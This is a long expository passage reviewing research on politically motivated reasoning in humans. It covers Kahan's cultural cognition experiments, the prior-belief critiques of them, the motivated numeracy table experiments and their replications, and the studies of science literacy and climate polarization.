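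Yet the same judges divided along cultural lines about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, just as the public did. Their training seems to have removed the bias only from legal questions. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to professional judgment, which they compare to a chess player's ability to see at a glance which positions are strong. Years of practice teach judges to focus on the features of a case that matter in law, but this doesn't help them interpret a graph of global temperatures.

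Finding no bias among 253 judges doesn't prove that there was none, but a sample of about as many law students was large enough to reveal bias in that group. A more serious limit is that these were short written exercises in which nobody won or lost anything. Judges may find it harder to stay neutral when they have strong opinions about the law itself, as they often do in constitutional cases.

Other experiments suggest that legal training does not protect judges from every irrelevant influence. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) found that judges were more willing to accept a medical marijuana defence from a married accountant than from an unemployed man on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Kahan and colleagues point out that the two men's medical conditions also differed. The accountant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the other man had occasional mild seizures, and the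 judges were right to consider this difference because the law required a serious or debilitating condition. Critics have made much the same objection to Kahan's own experiments.

### The problem of prior beliefs

Kahan and colleagues argue that an experiment can show that people's group commitments have biased their reasoning about a legal case. They call this inference "ironclad" if people with opposing identities reach different verdicts in response to a legally irrelevant change. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) disputes inferences of this kind by examining two standard designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to either a friendly or a hostile source, such as a political party. In both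 cases, the researchers hope to change only what people are motivated to believe, but they often change other things that affect people's reasoning, most importantly how well the information fits what people already believed.

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether Owen reads a study in which concealed-carry laws raise crime or one in which they lower it. The conclusion can affect his rating of the study in two ways. It may please or annoy him, and his feelings may distort his judgment. It may also seem likely or unlikely given what he has already read about guns, which can affect his judgment even if he doesn't care which conclusion is true. Because the coin toss was random, any systematic difference in ratings between the two versions must come from the conclusion. But the researcher still can't tell how much of the difference came from Owen's feelings and how much from his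 prior beliefs. His political group has probably influenced both what he wants and what he believes, so it may contribute to both effects.

Statisticians call the missing requirement excludability, which means that the random assignment must affect the outcome only through the cause under study. A drug trial would violate this requirement if patients who received the drug also got more nurse visits. If those patients recovered faster, researchers couldn't tell whether the drug or the extra visits were responsible.

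Prior beliefs could considerably affect whom people consider an expert in the expert experiment. Suppose an egalitarian communitarian is 90 percent sure that concealed handguns are dangerous. Based on the scientist's credentials, she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that he is a real expert. She assumes that a real expert gets the answer right 90 percent of the time, and anyone else gets it right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability she gives to his being a real expert should rise to 83 percent if he says that handguns are dangerous and fall to 52 percent if he says they are safe. A hierarchical individualist with the opposite opinion should respond in the opposite way.

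These two people disagree about the scientist's expertise, but they give the scientist's opinion the same weight. Each thinks the scientist is four times as likely to hold this opinion if it is true as if it is false. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as a distortion of this weight, but the experiment measured how people rated the scientist. Small differences in trust may also look large in the results. If people call someone an expert only when they are fairly confident, a moderate fall in confidence can turn many answers from yes to no.

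The explanation becomes less convincing as the credentials get better. If the same woman had started out 95 percent sure that the scientist was an expert, hearing the unwelcome opinion should have lowered her confidence only to 87 percent. The explanation can account for why so few hierarchical individualists accepted a member of the National Academy of Sciences who warned about climate change as an expert only if many of them gave the credentials little weight from the start. This is possible, since some people distrust universities in general, but it is an additional assumption that would need its own evidence.

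The protest experiment has the same problem. Opponents of abortion blockaded many American clinics in the 1980s and 1990s, and Congress passed a law against it in 1994. A juror who remembers this may reasonably expect a clinic protest to involve blocking. If the video doesn't clearly show whether anyone could get past the crowd near the door, she may rely on that expectation. Another juror may have heard more about unruly students at anti-military protests. Each could then see blocking in only one version of the video without wanting to see it in either.

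Courts would still object to this reasoning. Jurors are often legally required to ignore information that would help them guess correctly. American rules of evidence, for example, restrict the use of a person's character to show how that person probably behaved. A juror who breaks such a rule has treated one side unfairly but may not have reasoned badly about the facts. The protest experiment is therefore better evidence that jurors fail to be neutral than that they are epistemically irrational.

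The public's verdicts about the water bottles are harder to explain this way. The case specified what had happened, and no belief about immigrants or construction workers affects whether a bottle is debris. Members of the public may have answered a different question, such as whether the people who left the bottles deserved punishment. If so, their values influenced the verdict directly, as they are supposed to in judgments about punishment, and the experiment shows little about how people weigh evidence.

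### Kahan's reply and the nanotechnology experiment

Kahan knew of rival explanations before Tappin and colleagues set out this one. Part of his response is the "politically motivated reasoning paradigm", his name for both the account of bias and the preferred test already described. In that test, everyone judges the same evidence, and only its apparent relation to their group's position changes.

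One of his own experiments uses this design. Participants took the cognitive reflection test and then said whether they thought it was a good measure of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Before rating it, some read that people who accept climate change score higher, and others read that climate sceptics do. People on both sides thought better of the test when they had read that those who shared their group's view of climate change scored higher.

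This controls for differences in the test itself but not for prior beliefs. Someone who accepts climate change presumably thinks the evidence for it is good, and so that people who reject it have probably not thought very carefully. If those people did better on a test of careful thinking, the test would seem inaccurate, just as a thermometer would seem broken if it showed ice to be warmer than steam. Kahan can reply that the participants' opinions about climate sceptics also come from group loyalty. That may well be true, but the bias would then have occurred at an earlier stage, which the experiment did not measure.

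Kahan also argues that no single study can rule out every alternative explanation, and that researchers should test the same idea in many ways. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, he writes that any one result might have another explanation, but it would have to be a different one each time. Such a series of coincidences becomes less likely as results accumulate. He adds that if one alternative explained all the results equally well, the studies would be badly designed.

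This is a sound rule, but one alternative explanation, prior beliefs, fits most of the experiments. Prior beliefs could lead people to doubt an unwelcome expert, see blocking in an ambiguous video and distrust a test that favours their opponents. More experiments with the same weakness don't make the motivational explanation more likely than the one based on prior beliefs.

Kahan's best answer is an experiment on a subject people had few beliefs about. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan, Braman and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and machines. Most had heard little or nothing about it. Some answered without learning more, and their cultural values made no real difference to whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who first read a balanced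 account of possible benefits and risks, hierarchical individualists were much more favourable to nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians.

This result rules out the simplest version of the objection, because people could not have been defending an existing opinion about nanotechnology. The experiment is also unusual among those on polarization because it compared people who had read the information with people who had not. Guess and Coppock made a similar comparison for the death penalty and found no sign that mixed evidence moved the two sides' views further apart.

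But people who know nothing about nanotechnology still have beliefs about technology. An egalitarian communitarian may think that companies often hide the dangers of their products, and a hierarchical individualist may think that activists often exaggerate them. These beliefs are of little use until they learn what nanotechnology is. Once they read that it is a new industrial technology with possible health risks, each has a reason to take a different part of the account more seriously. Careful reasoners can move in opposite directions when they differ about a second question like this, as in the example of police officers and burglary records. The experiment shows that cultural groups can divide over new evidence even if they weren't already divided over the subject, but it doesn't show that their members wanted a particular answer.

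Kahan's scales for measuring culture make the difficulty worse because several of their statements are partly claims about fact, such as that free markets are the best way to supply people with what they need, that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money, and that discrimination against minorities is still a serious problem. A person's score therefore reflects beliefs about how society works as well as preferences about how it should work. When hierarchical individualists doubt a scientist who wants more regulation, they may do so because they believe regulation usually fails.

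The social psychologist Sander van der Linden made a related criticism in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis* (2016). He argued that the theory risks being circular, because it measures culture by people's social and political attitudes and then uses culture to explain similar attitudes. If someone objects to most government regulation, it isn't surprising that he also objects to regulating carbon emissions, and calling the first attitude his culture adds little to the explanation. The criticism applies most strongly to surveys that correlate values with opinions, and less to the experiments, in which the researchers changed the description of a protest or a scientist's opinion and people's answers changed too.

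Van der Linden also doubts that people are as resistant to experts as the theory suggests. He and other researchers found in experiments that telling Americans that almost all climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of that agreement, including among conservatives. This result is compatible with Kahan's finding about individual scientists, because people can dismiss one scientist more easily than almost all of them.

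Researchers could try to separate group loyalty from prior belief by measuring everyone's beliefs and comparing people who share them but belong to different groups. Kahan could object that if group loyalty produced those beliefs, this comparison would remove part of the effect he wants to study. And if the measurements were crude, some differences in belief would remain and could be mistaken for the effect of motive. Other researchers have instead tried asking people to judge a study's methods before they learn its conclusion. The Team Spain experiment separated loyalty from belief by using random teams. Kahan's experiments concern loyalties that matter far more to people, but they don't separate the two, so they can't establish how much of the division is irrational.

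### Why a mistaken belief might be worth having

If people do protect their identities in this way, Kahan thinks it often serves them well. A single voter or consumer has almost no effect on how much carbon the world emits, so if she is wrong about climate change, neither she nor anyone she cares about will suffer for her mistake. But if everyone around her treats the issue as a sign of whose side a person is on, disagreeing with them could make her seem untrustworthy or stupid, and she may lose friends or even her job. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, it is therefore rational for her to handle evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with her group.

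Kahan claims that people unconsciously settle into habits of thought that serve their interests. He does not mean that she makes this calculation. He thinks people can barely choose a belief deliberately for its advantages, since to believe something is to think it true. He also expects people who are good with numbers and arguments to be better at defending their group's position, and he and others have tested this prediction separately.

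If all citizens judge climate science by what their friends will think, the country may fail to deal with a danger to every group in it. Yet no individual can improve matters much by reasoning more honestly. Kahan compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal, but together they ruin the pasture.

The argument is convincing about how little a person loses by being wrong about the climate, but less so about how much she loses by disagreeing with the people around her. Many people seldom discuss the climate, and many families stay close while disagreeing about it. Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology. He thinks the groups that matter are the people they have ties to, and he uses political outlook only as a rough guide to who those people are. How much a person gains by keeping a belief then depends on what her friends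 and relatives would do if she changed her mind, and the experiments didn't measure that.

She could also agree with her friends in public and keep her doubts to herself, which would protect her friendships without requiring a false belief. Kahan argues that beliefs reliably lead people to act in ways that show where they stand, and sincerity is probably easier to keep up than pretence. But pretending would take little effort for an opinion that comes up twice a year.

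The balance also changes when a mistake has personal consequences. A farmer choosing which crops to plant can lose money by misjudging the climate, whatever his neighbours believe. Kahan accepts this, and notes that people are also parents, workers and professionals, with interests that false beliefs would harm. The judges' behaviour is consistent with this, since they set their politics aside where their job requires it.

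### Protecting an identity against misleading evidence

Most philosophers think that reasoning to protect an identity is epistemically irrational, even when it is useful, because whether a belief protects a group generally has no connection with whether it is true. In 2025, however, such reasoning was defended on the philosophical grounds that it can sometimes help people find the truth.

Part of the defence is that a community benefits if some of its members refuse to follow the evidence available at a given time, because that evidence can be misleading. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria often cause stomach ulcers, other scientists ridiculed them because the existing evidence suggested that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid. In simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010), communities with some stubborn members were less likely to abandon a better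 theory too early. People who care about an identity may be stubborn in the same useful way, provided they share their evidence and give in when the case against them is strong enough.

This would justify having some stubborn people in a community, but it doesn't make any one of them reasonable. A stubborn scientist may help her colleagues and still believe something her evidence doesn't support. The benefit also depends on what the stubborn people are defending. If everyone with influence belongs to the same group, identity protection will make the community worse at noticing that it is wrong.

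The bolder part of the defence concerns oppressed groups. When powerful people decide which questions to study and whose testimony to record, the evidence that reaches everyone may be biased against people without power. In 1873, for example, the Boston physician Edward Clarke argued that intense study damaged women's reproductive health. A woman who wanted to attend university had little published research to answer him with, since men ran almost all the institutions that could have produced it. If she had rejected his argument because it insulted women, she would have reached the right conclusion. On this view, such resistance is epistemically permissible as well as morally admirable, because rules that suit fair conditions may not suit conditions where the evidence is systematically misleading, but identity-protective reasoning that serves to preserve a dominant group's ignorance is still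 wrong.

The woman's case looks strongest if she knows that doctors have often been wrong about women, or knows women who studied hard and stayed healthy. But that is evidence that Clarke is unreliable, and a careful reasoner with no stake in the matter would use it too. If she has no such evidence and rejects his argument only because it offends her, she is right by luck, much as Tim was lucky to grow up in a family that accepted climate science. Her identity might still help by making her look for flaws that other readers would miss, but it is the flaws she finds that would justify her doubt.

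The permission would also be difficult to apply. Members of many groups, including groups on opposite sides of the same dispute, believe that universities, newspapers or governments treat them unfairly. To know whether they are entitled to resist the evidence, they would have to judge whether it is biased against them, and the wish to protect their identity could influence that judgment too.

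## The skin cream and gun control experiment and its replications

If people reason to protect their standing in a group, those who reason well should be better at protecting it. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Motivated System 2 reasoning is the claim that people who reason more or better use that ability to defend their group's position, and so become more polarized. This claim goes further than Stanovich and West's finding that ability offers little protection against myside bias. If Kahan is right, teaching people statistics will not bring them together on gun control and could drive them further apart.

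### A table that misleads people in a hurry

The main evidence for the claim comes from an experiment that Kahan, Dawson and colleagues describe in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults nine short problems to measure their numeracy, which is the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. The average participant solved 3.7 of them. Each participant then saw the results of an invented study. In one version, it tested a new cream for skin rashes:

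| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

The correct answer is that the cream made things worse. Of the 298 people who used it, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of the 128 who did not. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to compare along the top row, where 223 users got better and only 75 got worse. The other is to compare down the left column, where 223 people got better with the cream and only 107 without it. Both shortcuts ignore how many people were in each group.

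The researchers made a second version by swapping the column headings, and two more by replacing the patients with cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. All four versions used the same numbers, and each participant saw only one.

| Topic | What the 223 counts | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Users whose rash got better | The cream helps | The cream harms |
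| Skin cream | Users whose rash got worse | The cream harms | The cream helps |
| Handgun ban | Cities with a ban where crime fell | The ban reduces crime | The ban increases crime |
| Handgun ban | Cities with a ban where crime rose | The ban increases crime | The ban reduces crime |

Overall, 59 percent of participants answered wrongly, a worse result than random guessing would produce. Political outlook made no meaningful difference to how well people read the skin cream tables, but numeracy did. Among people who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, roughly the top tenth, 75 percent got the skin cream answer right.

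People did better on the handgun problem when the correct answer suited their politics, and numeracy helped them mainly then. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had solved seven numeracy problems with people who had solved three. When the data supported their side, highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 points more likely. When the data went against their side, the advantage was only 3 points for the conservatives and 11 for the liberals, both of which could be due to chance.

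The most numerate people were the most polarized. Less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among highly numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points.

Suppose Ruth and Owen are both good at arithmetic, and both see the version in which 223 cities with a ban had less crime. Owen, who supports gun control, glances at the 223, concludes that the ban worked and stops there. Ruth dislikes that conclusion, so she works out the percentages and discovers that cities without a ban did better. If she were bad at arithmetic, she might be just as annoyed but fail to find the mistake. Kahan and colleagues explain their results by proposing that numerate people make the effort to calculate only when the easy answer threatens their side.

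The finding became famous, but the evidence for it was weaker than the sample size suggests. The gap among highly numerate partisans was 20 points wider than among the others, with a margin of error of 16 points. Only about 110 participants can have solved seven or more numeracy problems. About half of them saw a handgun table, which leaves roughly 14 highly numerate people for each combination of table version and political side. The model also used everyone else's answers, but few of its data came from people at the level of numeracy that mattered most.

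Kahan and colleagues also found, without having predicted it, that a person with average numeracy and moderate politics was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed that it reduced crime. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected such a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations can affect how they read a table even when they have no wish to defend a party.

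### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to find that numeracy widens the gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The success was an Australian experiment by Nurse and Grant, who asked 504 people about climate change instead of guns. Kahan and Peters also replicated the original experiment with 1,596 people, though an independent replication would be more persuasive.

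Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, give a more favourable count, which includes two further American successes. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers use "motivated numeracy" both for the finding that people read a table better when its message suits them and for the finding that this gap grows with numeracy. Connor and colleagues report reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but they found only the first of these.

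Connor and colleagues had 746 participants, most of them British, read a table about skin cream or about whether stricter border controls reduce radicalization among immigrants. Political outlook affected how well people read the immigration table, but there was no sign that numeracy strengthened this effect. Unlike in the original experiment, everyone first spent ten minutes researching the topic online. The researchers could also afford fewer than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned for, so they could have missed a small interaction between numeracy and political outlook.

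In 2021, Persson and colleagues avoided the problem of sample size by recruiting about 3,000 participants, and they preregistered their analysis plan. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that Persson's team found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed. Yu and Opfer also describe research where more numerate people were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas and company profits. If numeracy widens some gaps and narrows others, a researcher who studies only one topic could easily find either pattern.

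Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Americans on the original tables and found no significant effect of numeracy on political bias. When they replaced political outlook with what each person had believed about gun control or skin cream before seeing the data, numeracy did seem to matter. More numerate people were better at reading tables that agreed with their earlier belief and worse at reading tables that disagreed with it, even when the subject was skin cream. Yu and Opfer suggest that people who are good with numbers may simply be overconfident.

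The analysis was unplanned, and the data have some odd features. Participants read the skin cream data correctly 61 percent of the time when the data contradicted their beliefs about the cream, but only 37 percent of the time when the data supported them. Neither motivated reasoning nor sensible use of prior beliefs would produce that pattern. A result from such a sample needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

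Kahan and Peters responded to the early failures by arguing that a fair test needs a large sample that represents typical Americans, and that the replications had used small groups of whoever was easy to recruit. This concern is reasonable, because people who take online surveys for a dollar may be unusually educated or interested in politics, and a sample with few strong conservatives is poorly suited to detecting political bias. If Kahan and Peters were right, the effect would return in a large and representative sample.

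### A test on a representative sample

Stagnaro and colleagues ran that test in January 2022. Their 2,355 participants, twice as many as in the original experiment, came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits by randomly sampling American households rather than accepting volunteers. Before starting, they checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough.

Each participant answered questions about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They stated their position, took a nine-item numeracy test and then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The numbers in the table were the ones Kahan and colleagues had used.

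People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Stagnaro and colleagues estimated how much this gap changed as numeracy rose, which is called an interaction. The estimate was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. If there were no interaction, an estimate at least that far from zero would occur 94 percent of the time (P = 0.94). Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the right answer suited people's politics.

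The results on gun control, the original topic, didn't support the theory either. The political gap was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among those with above-average numeracy, the reverse of the 2013 result. This reversal could be due to chance, since each topic had fewer than 500 participants. The gap seemed to grow with numeracy only on taxation, and that could also be due to chance.

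Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the policy's effects. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief, but the political gap remained at about 8 points. Numeracy did not change the effect of prior beliefs either. This last result counts against the pattern Yu and Opfer found, and it comes from a much better sample.

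Kahan's claim about ability therefore failed the test that his objection called for, but the finding that people read data better when the data suit their side held up. Commentators who cite the original experiment to show that clever people are the most biased are relying on the claim that failed, but critics who dismiss the whole experiment are ignoring a result that holds up in a large and representative sample.

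The surviving effect is harder to excuse than biased ratings of studies or scientists, where the plausibility of the conclusion is relevant. Here people only had to say what a table showed, and the correct answer did not depend on whether gun control works. An 8-point gap remained after allowing for prior beliefs, which suggests that something else, possibly loyalty, contributed to it. This is not proof, because a survey question measures beliefs imperfectly.

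### Tables about COVID-19

The political gap does not appear on every divisive subject. For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans similar tables in October 2020, days before the US presidential election. The tables covered lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects and the drug hydroxychloroquine, which Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. Republicans and Democrats performed almost identically on every topic, though the researchers had expected them to read the tables differently, and numeracy did not change the result. The combined analysis included 880 people, so it would probably have detected a gap of nine points.

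People's expectations did have a large effect. Maguire and colleagues designed one table to be politically neutral, on whether a dry cough is more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu. When the data showed that it was, 84 percent of participants answered correctly, but when the headings were swapped so that the same numbers showed it was less common, 91 percent answered wrongly. By then most people had heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19, and they seem to have answered from memory.

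Maguire and colleagues conclude that people's answers came from prior beliefs and a lack of reasoning, not from a wish to defend their party. The cough table supports this well, since neither party had a stake in it. The explanation fits the mask and lockdown tables less well, because the parties disagreed about those measures at the time. If people were answering from their beliefs, Republicans and Democrats should have given different answers, whether or not they wanted to defend their party. Perhaps the parties disagreed more about whether the government should require masks than about whether masks work. Maguire and colleagues did not measure prior beliefs, so their data can't show whether this is true.

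### Making the data easier to read

If people fall back on their politics because the arithmetic is tedious, an easier table should reduce the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, describe an earlier experiment that tried this, using tables with figures such as 20 and 10 in one row and 15 and 15 in the other. It is easy to see that 20 out of 30 is more than half, and both shortcuts also lead to the right answer here. People made fewer mistakes on the easy tables, but their mistakes favoured their own side nearly as much as before.

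Gustafsson and colleagues thought this still left the task too hard, because people had to realize that they should compare proportions. They ran two experiments, each with about 1,000 people in Britain. Participants saw a table of results from an invented study of whether German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms had more or less support for Islamic extremism. Everyone read the table first without help and then with help. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to obedience, tradition and punishment. High scorers would presumably expect the prayer rooms to increase extremism.

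In the first experiment, the help was a short text below the table that explained the calculation and worked out the percentages. Overall accuracy rose from 53 to 63 percent, but the bias shrank only slightly. In the second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues put the percentages inside the table, next to the original numbers. The results were as follows.

| Group | Correct answer | Without percentages | With percentages |
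|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | Extremism increased | 64% | 64% |
| High authoritarianism | Extremism decreased | 31% | 62% |
| Low authoritarianism | Extremism increased | 47% | 74% |
| Low authoritarianism | Extremism decreased | 66% | 87% |

The gap among people with high scores fell from 33 points to 2. Among people with low scores, it fell only from 19 points to 13, and neither the 19-point gap nor the 13-point gap is clearly distinguishable from chance.

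The experiment had no control group that saw the same table twice without help, so part of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. A second look is less likely to explain all of it, because participants in the first experiment also had one, along with the percentages in a paragraph of text, and stayed biased. Many of them seem not to have read the paragraph. Even with the percentages in the table, more than a third of the people with high scores still answered wrongly. They did so about equally often in both versions, so their mistakes look more like carelessness than loyalty to a side.

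Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two bars of equal length, coloured to show what share of each group had improved, so that people could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent, but the bars helped no more on gun control than on skin cream and did not reduce bias. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Dieckmann and colleagues told people that a gun law would prevent somewhere between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults and asked which numbers in that range were most likely. Supporters of gun rights favoured the high numbers and others the low ones, but a simple graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely greatly reduced the difference. Clearer data thus sometimes reduce bias and sometimes only reduce mistakes in general, and nobody has yet shown why the results vary.

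### Laziness and motive

Laziness alone cannot produce a political gap. Someone who has no opinion about guns and doesn't bother to calculate will use the shortcut on both versions of the table and get both wrong. If lazy people make more mistakes when the correct answer is unwelcome, their answers must also depend on what they expect or want the data to show.

Guessing from an expectation can be sensible. If Owen can't understand a table about handgun bans but has good reason to think that such bans reduce crime, his best guess is that a study of them found the same. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that the biased answers in these experiments are irrational whatever their cause, because the question was about the numbers in the table and not about the world. This is right about anyone who could read the table and let an opinion override it, but too harsh on people who couldn't understand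 it and made an informed guess.

If guessing explains the bias, the political gap should shrink as numeracy rises, because fewer people need to guess. Suppose that 20 percent of less numerate people and 60 percent of more numerate people can work out the table, and that everyone else picks the answer that fits their politics 60 percent of the time. The gap should then be 16 points among the less numerate and 8 among the more numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues found a shrinking gap for gun control but no change when the five topics were combined, so guessing may explain part of the bias but probably not all of it. The simpler tables that Gustafsson and colleagues describe also suggest this, since people kept making partisan mistakes when there was little left to work out. Some of those people, though, may have thought they were being asked for their opinion of the policy.

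Motive and laziness can also work together, as they do in Kahan's explanation. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, argue that for this reason the original result would not support his theory even if it were reliable. Politically motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, distorts the weight of evidence, and Ruth does not do this in the handgun example. She dislikes the tempting answer, so she does the arithmetic and gets it right. Her politics give her a reason to calculate but do not distort the calculation. Owen does not distort anything either, because he uses a common shortcut and stops. They conclude that Kahan's explanation involves motivation to reason, and perhaps to avoid reasoning, but no motivated reasoning.

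They also point out a gap in the explanation. Highly numerate people worked out the skin cream table even though it didn't threaten their politics, so the lack of a threat can't be why people like Owen stopped early when the table was about guns. Perhaps they were afraid of what a calculation might reveal. Gustafsson and colleagues have some evidence that fits this. In their second experiment, highly numerate people were right 85 percent of the time about skin cream but only 75 percent about prayer rooms, while less numerate people did about equally badly on both. But strong expectations about prayer rooms could also have made numerate people less inclined to check.

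Glüer-Pagin and Spectre have a good case about the label if we use Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning. A broader definition would also cover the choice of what to check, and someone who checks only the answers they dislike would clearly meet it. Such a person may do every calculation honestly, but their uncorrected mistakes will mostly favour their own side.

The percentages reduced the bias, which could happen whether the bias came from people's expectations or from their wishes. People who relied on expectations to save effort no longer need them once they can see the percentages, and people who wanted a particular answer find it harder to build the respectable case that Kunda thought they need. Under either explanation, a clear enough table should reduce the bias, but the bias could return when the evidence is spread over dozens of studies that nobody has summarized this way.

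## Whether more reasoning widens the divide over climate change

Numeracy does not seem to increase bias when people read a table, but in surveys, numerate people disagree more than others about some public issues, most famously climate change. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested the popular idea that people worry too little about the climate because they understand too little science. It used a January 2010 survey of a representative sample of 1,540 American adults.

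### A large gap that grows slightly

Participants rated the risk from climate change between 0 and 10. They also answered eight science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 numeracy problems. Those with higher scores rated the risk very slightly lower, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, although they should have rated it higher if ignorance made people complacent.

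Cultural values made a far larger difference. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. People who knew more about science and were better with numbers were slightly more concerned in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the second (−0.12), so the gap between the groups was widest among the people with the most knowledge and skill.

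The extra division was small. In Kahan and colleagues' regression model, the gap between typical members of the two groups is about 4.7 points among people with low scores and 5.6 points among people with high scores. Letting the gap widen with scores raised the share of variation the model explained from 30 to 31 percent, which was only just a statistically significant improvement. People who knew little science were already deeply divided, and skill at reasoning can't explain much of that division.

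The same survey asked about nuclear power, and the gap again grew with science literacy and numeracy. But this time both groups worried less as their scores rose, and hierarchical individualists' concern fell about twice as fast. This fits poorly with the theory that people use their abilities to defend their group's position. If it were right, the most capable egalitarian communitarians should have been the most worried, because their group tends to think nuclear power is dangerous.

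Kahan and colleagues concluded that knowledge and reasoning skill help people find evidence for their group's position and explain away the rest. They called this their best provisional understanding and said experiments should test it.

### Cognitive reflection on the left and right

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) reported one such experiment, with 1,750 American adults. This was the study in which people rated the cognitive reflection test after reading either that climate sceptics do better on it or that people who accept climate change do. Kahan also wanted to know whether conservatives are especially biased, as some psychologists had argued from questionnaires about dogmatism and the desire for certainty.

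He found no sign that conservatives were more biased than liberals. On a six-point scale, liberal Democrats rated the test 0.86 points lower when it favoured climate sceptics than when it favoured their own side. Conservative Republicans rated it 0.75 points lower when it favoured people who accept climate change than when it favoured sceptics. The difference between these figures could easily be chance. Conservatives did about as well as liberals on the test, and Republicans did slightly better than Democrats, averaging 0.66 correct answers out of three compared with 0.52.

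The evidence that reasoning ability widens the divide was mixed. When participants read that sceptics did better on the test, the partisan gap in how many people considered it valid was 28 percentage points wider among high scorers than among low scorers, with a margin of error of 19 points. When they read that sceptics did worse, the gap was only 8 points wider among high scorers, a difference that could be due to chance. Kahan suggests that low scorers may have missed the point of the first version because its wording was dense and the idea of closed-minded climate believers was less familiar.

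That is plausible, but it weakens the case for motivated reasoning. People who understand a surprising claim can notice that it conflicts with their beliefs even if they have no group to defend. Kahan later wrote that experiments had "caught" people "in the act" of using advanced reasoning to protect their identities. A result that appeared in only one of two conditions and has another explanation does not justify such confidence.

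### Why ability is a poor stand-in for reasoning

People who do well on these tests also tend to have more education and to know more, including more about the claims made by sources on their own side. This could widen the gap between groups even if everybody weighed evidence the same way.

Suppose Ruth's newspaper mostly prints articles casting doubt on human-caused warming, while Owen's mostly prints articles supporting it. Both start out undecided, and each article deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the direction it argues. If they read two articles each, Owen will be 69 percent sure that humans are warming the planet and Ruth 31 percent sure. If they read six each, the figures will be 92 and 8 percent. The gap grows from 38 points to 84 because they have read more, even though they treat each article the same way. They should allow for how their editors choose articles, but light readers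 may neglect this as much as heavy readers do.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) notes that the same pattern appears in American opinion on fracking, evolution and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. More examples don't help identify the cause, because capable people could have absorbed more of their side's information on each subject. To identify it, researchers need to measure what people already believe or change how much people reason.

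### Taking prior beliefs into account

In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried the first approach in three studies. They used the kind of experiment that had seemed to support Kahan, in which people evaluate new information that favours one side or the other, but they also asked participants what they already believed about the issue. Once they took those beliefs into account, political identity still affected people's evaluations, but its effect was no longer stronger in more capable people. Ability tended instead to increase the effect of prior beliefs.

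Even this compares how people rate information, which is a poor guide to how much the information changes their beliefs. Tappin and colleagues point out that in Kunda's caffeine study, the women who drank a lot of caffeine and doubted the article still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of disease.

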